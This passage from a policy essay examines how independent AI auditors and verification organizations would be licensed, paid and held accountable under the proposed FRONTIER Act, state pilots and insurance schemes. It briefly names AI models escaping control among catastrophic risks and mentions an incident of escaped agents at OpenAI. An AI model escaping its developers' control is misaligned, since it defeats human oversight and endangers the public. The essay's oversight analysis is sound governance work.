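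AVERI has its own connections to this market through two of its funders, AIUC and Fathom. Coefficient Giving and Halcyon Futures have also funded it. If more developers needed audits, AIUC would gain, and so would the policy agenda of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on private verification. Neither would obviously gain from lenient audits, so their interests are a reason to check AVERI's case for more audits more carefully than its case for strict ones.

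### Jobs, donors and the next invitation

Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and executives signed an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) defines independence much more precisely than the accord does. Under its definition, developers should not own or govern an evaluation organisation or have other significant business with it, and the organisation's pay should not depend on its findings. Its funding arrangements should also make it confident that it will stay funded after an unflattering report.

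The letter also calls for the same access as a developer's senior risk staff have, and for findings to be published after a limited period for redacting sensitive details. Brundage, Andrew Freedman of Fathom and Rajiv Dattani of AIUC signed it in their personal capacities. The letter refers to a fuller standard, AEF-1, which METR and some other evaluators have begun to use.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are as independent as this suggests. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the Forum's twelve member organisations as closely tied to the AI industry through donors and staff. Dattani, for example, also sits on METR's board. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been criticised for links to effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much of the work on extreme AI risks.

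In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the same critic argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The critic adds that the standard allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot remove the pressure on evaluators who want access to the next model.

The post illustrates these gaps with an invented evaluator whose sister works at the company he is evaluating and offers him a much better job while he is still testing its model. A ban on fees that depend on results would not prevent that offer. The example is not evidence that any evaluator has softened a report, and some of these ties are hard to avoid when most people who understand frontier models have worked with their makers. But paying auditors from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would remove only one of several pressures. A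 rule against job talks during an evaluation would be easy to add.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

None of these conditions binds a developer that prefers a weaker audit, which is one reason legislators are interested in requiring audits. California and dozens of other governments want to make them mandatory, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Tech Policy Press notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already describes situations in which developers need an independent assessment.

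In the United States, the leading proposal is to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers against public safety goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the underlying idea "regulatory markets", and she and Jack Clark develop it for AI in *Regulatory Markets*. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must pay one of them for oversight. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

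The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version. A developer that met the standards of a licensed private body would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, as *Liability for misuse of models* explains. Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written into law go out of date quickly. A private regulator can hire specialists and change its tests within weeks. Competition gives it a reason to find tests that are cheaper or catch more problems.

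Whether competition between private regulators helps depends on what the government can measure. If the goal were to keep a factory's waste water under a legal limit, a regulator whose clients kept exceeding it would lose its licence, so regulators would compete to get factories under the limit at the lowest cost. AI catastrophes are too rare to provide that kind of feedback, so a regulator could attract developers with easy tests and keep a clean record for years. Something similar may have happened in credit ratings, which became less informative as Fitch gained market share.

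Fathom partly concedes this point. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for compulsory verification of catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, and voluntary verification of ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom thinks a competitive market suits the voluntary part better, and leaves open whether there should be only one IVO.

### Which developers the bill covers

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It has support from both parties but has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

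The bill applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company's duties depend on its size, including its affiliates, over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

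The revenue need not come from AI, so Google and Meta pass that threshold on advertising alone.

The yearly audit encourages checklist compliance. If a developer's framework calls for one test of biological risk before each release, the auditor checks that the test took place, whereas an IVO would have to judge whether one test was enough. An IVO would also have to examine models that the developer uses only in-house, which most certificates don't cover.

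The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to create certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. These are mainly risks to the public, which paid ratings cover worse than any other subject.

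However, the standard for passing is vague. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model has expected benefits of $50 billion, one IVO might estimate a 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident, an expected loss of $10 billion, and pass it. Another might estimate a 10% chance, an expected loss of $100 billion, and fail it. Nobody has the data to show which is right, and a developer that could guess their views in advance would hire the first.

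### How an IVO gets its licence and reports

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on these decisions.

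Each IVO therefore proposes its own tests, and the government approves them. This lets IVOs experiment, as Hadfield wants, but it lets developers choose between tests as well as testers. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, and much would depend on how strict they were.

The IVO must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A hospital group choosing a chatbot could read these on the developer's website without signing the confidentiality terms that usually come with a SOC 2 report.

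If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Of the powers in any American plan, this is the closest to the Gujarat regulator's power to cut off a factory's electricity.

IVO assessments would not start soon. If the bill became law in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due 180 days later, by the end of July. Very large developers would then have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence granted to one with room for a client. If that licence came in January 2028, the deadline would be January 2029. After that, refusing to hire an IVO could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year.

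### Who would choose and pay the IVO

The developer would "retain" its IVO, which in ordinary contracts means choosing and paying it, but the bill does not state who pays. It sets no minimum term for the contract and does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report.

For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The section on IVOs does not repeat these bans and relies on conflict-of-interest regulations that the Under Secretary has yet to write.

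Those regulations must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to examine their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The lead assessor must also certify in each report that the IVO has no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them.

The requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry could be strict or have almost no effect, depending on how the Under Secretary interprets it. An IVO whose whole income came from three AI developers would not be independent in the ordinary sense. If the Under Secretary took that view, no IVO could fund itself from developers' fees, and Congress would need to find another source of money. If the Under Secretary looked only at ownership and past jobs, IVOs paid by developers would easily meet the requirement.

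### What an IVO could lose by being wrong

A licensed IVO would face little risk from lawsuits. If a model it had assessed was involved in a catastrophe, people who lost property could not sue the IVO, even over a deliberately false report. People who were injured and the families of those killed could sue only if they had clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused the harm. The act's section on IVOs sets no fine for knowingly misreporting, although general laws against deceiving the government might apply.

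Without this immunity, a single claim after a disaster could far exceed a specialist firm's total income, and few firms would enter a business where an accident they did not cause could bankrupt them. But the immunity also protects firms whose work was careless.

The main penalty is therefore loss of the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if the IVO's plan is misleading, the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work, its methods go out of date or its independence is compromised. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the safety standard, unless it shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

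That defence gives an IVO a selfish reason to report problems, because it is safer if it writes a weakness down than if it overlooks it as a favour. It might list every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones hard to find, but even that would be more useful than a report with no findings.

The threat of losing a licence works only if someone discovers lenient reports. In a made-up example, an IVO's licence is worth $30 million to it, and its largest client is worth $10 million. If a harsh report has a 30% chance of driving the client away, honesty costs the IVO $3 million on average. If only a disaster would expose a lenient report, and the chance of one is 1%, leniency costs $300,000 on average, so the IVO does better by being lenient.

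Under the bill, the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. In the example, if one report in five were reassessed, and reassessment always exposed a lenient report, leniency would cost the IVO $6 million, twice as much as honesty. The clause would allow backchecks like those in Gujarat, but it does not require them, or require a different IVO to carry them out. An Under Secretary who wanted to avoid conflict with developers could choose not to order any.

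### Connecticut's pilot and California's failed bill

State plans have offered developers rewards instead of threatening them with fines. AI Frontiers describes two of them.

| Plan | Status | Who approves the verifier | What certification does for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Under Secretary of Commerce | Satisfies a legal duty |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law since spring 2026 | The state's consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | Helps it in court, without full protection |
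| California's SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | The state attorney general | Would have shielded it from tort liability |

A shield against tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed, can make certification attractive even when the law doesn't require it. But the developer is then paying partly for legal protection, which is close to the "license from a government" that McGuire warned the SEC about in credit ratings. Fathom backed SB 813. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A full liability shield for passing an easy test would be an example.

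Connecticut's version is more cautious. A certificate helps a company defend itself in a lawsuit, but an injured person can still win. Because the state may approve only a handful of IVOs, officials could watch each one closely. A pilot could also show how often IVOs turn applicants away, if the state published the numbers.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. Connecticut's pilot could probably continue to the extent that it is voluntary. States could still set conditions for the AI they buy, so they could demand strict audits from developers that want to sell to them.

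### Insurance as an alternative referee

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, accepts much of the case for private oversight. But it objects that under all of these plans developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives those organisations a reason to be lenient.

The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Developers would still choose and pay a private company, but that company would risk its own capital. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, an insurer needs about $10 million a year just to cover the expected cost. An insurer that ignores the danger and charges $5 million to win the client can expect to lose $5 million a year, while an equally careless IVO would keep its fee.

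Mandatory insurance closes a gap in AIUC's model, which lets a vendor hold a certificate without buying a policy. It also forces a developer that no insurer will cover to change something or stop.

But competition can weaken insurers' judgment too when losses are rare. If the yearly risk of a claim is 1%, there is about a 90% chance of no claims in ten years. A careless insurer would look profitable for most of that time and would take clients from careful competitors. Insurance regulators try to prevent this by requiring insurers to hold enough capital, but they would have to estimate the risk themselves to know how much is enough. And insurers have no financial reason to prevent losses above their policy limits.

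*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer that would put the frontier companies' own money at risk. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. If one member's accident cost the others money, members would have a reason to watch one another closely, and they would understand the technology better than most insurers do. But they would also share an interest in standards that none of them found too expensive. Dattani's company, AIUC, could benefit from a larger insurance market.

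Insurance and IVOs can also work together. CSIS recommends licensing IVOs and building a federal database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some of the loss records they lack. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer whose IVO had reported serious weaknesses, or hire a second IVO to check the first. Unlike a developer seeking approval, the insurer would be paying for an accurate assessment.

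### How much of the objection the bill answers

Several clauses of the FRONTIER Act limit what a developer can gain by choosing its own IVO. The developer cannot hide a bad report from the government, which receives it at the same time. The developer must also give the IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the report must describe any serious limits on that access. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents had no right to such access. An IVO's licence also depends on its record, so an IVO that is too lenient risks losing it.

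These clauses make a dishonest report riskier for an IVO, but an IVO that honestly reports serious problems can still lose its client, and others will notice. To address this, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report every year on how independent IVOs are and recommend changes.

Congress could fix this problem without rewriting the bill. The Under Secretary could assign an IVO to each developer for several years, taking expertise into account, and the developer could object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. The bill already requires large developers to pay the government a yearly fee to cover the cost of registering them. A larger fee could also pay the IVOs, at a rate the Under Secretary set in advance. Developers would still bear the cost, but an IVO would not risk losing a contract by failing one of them.
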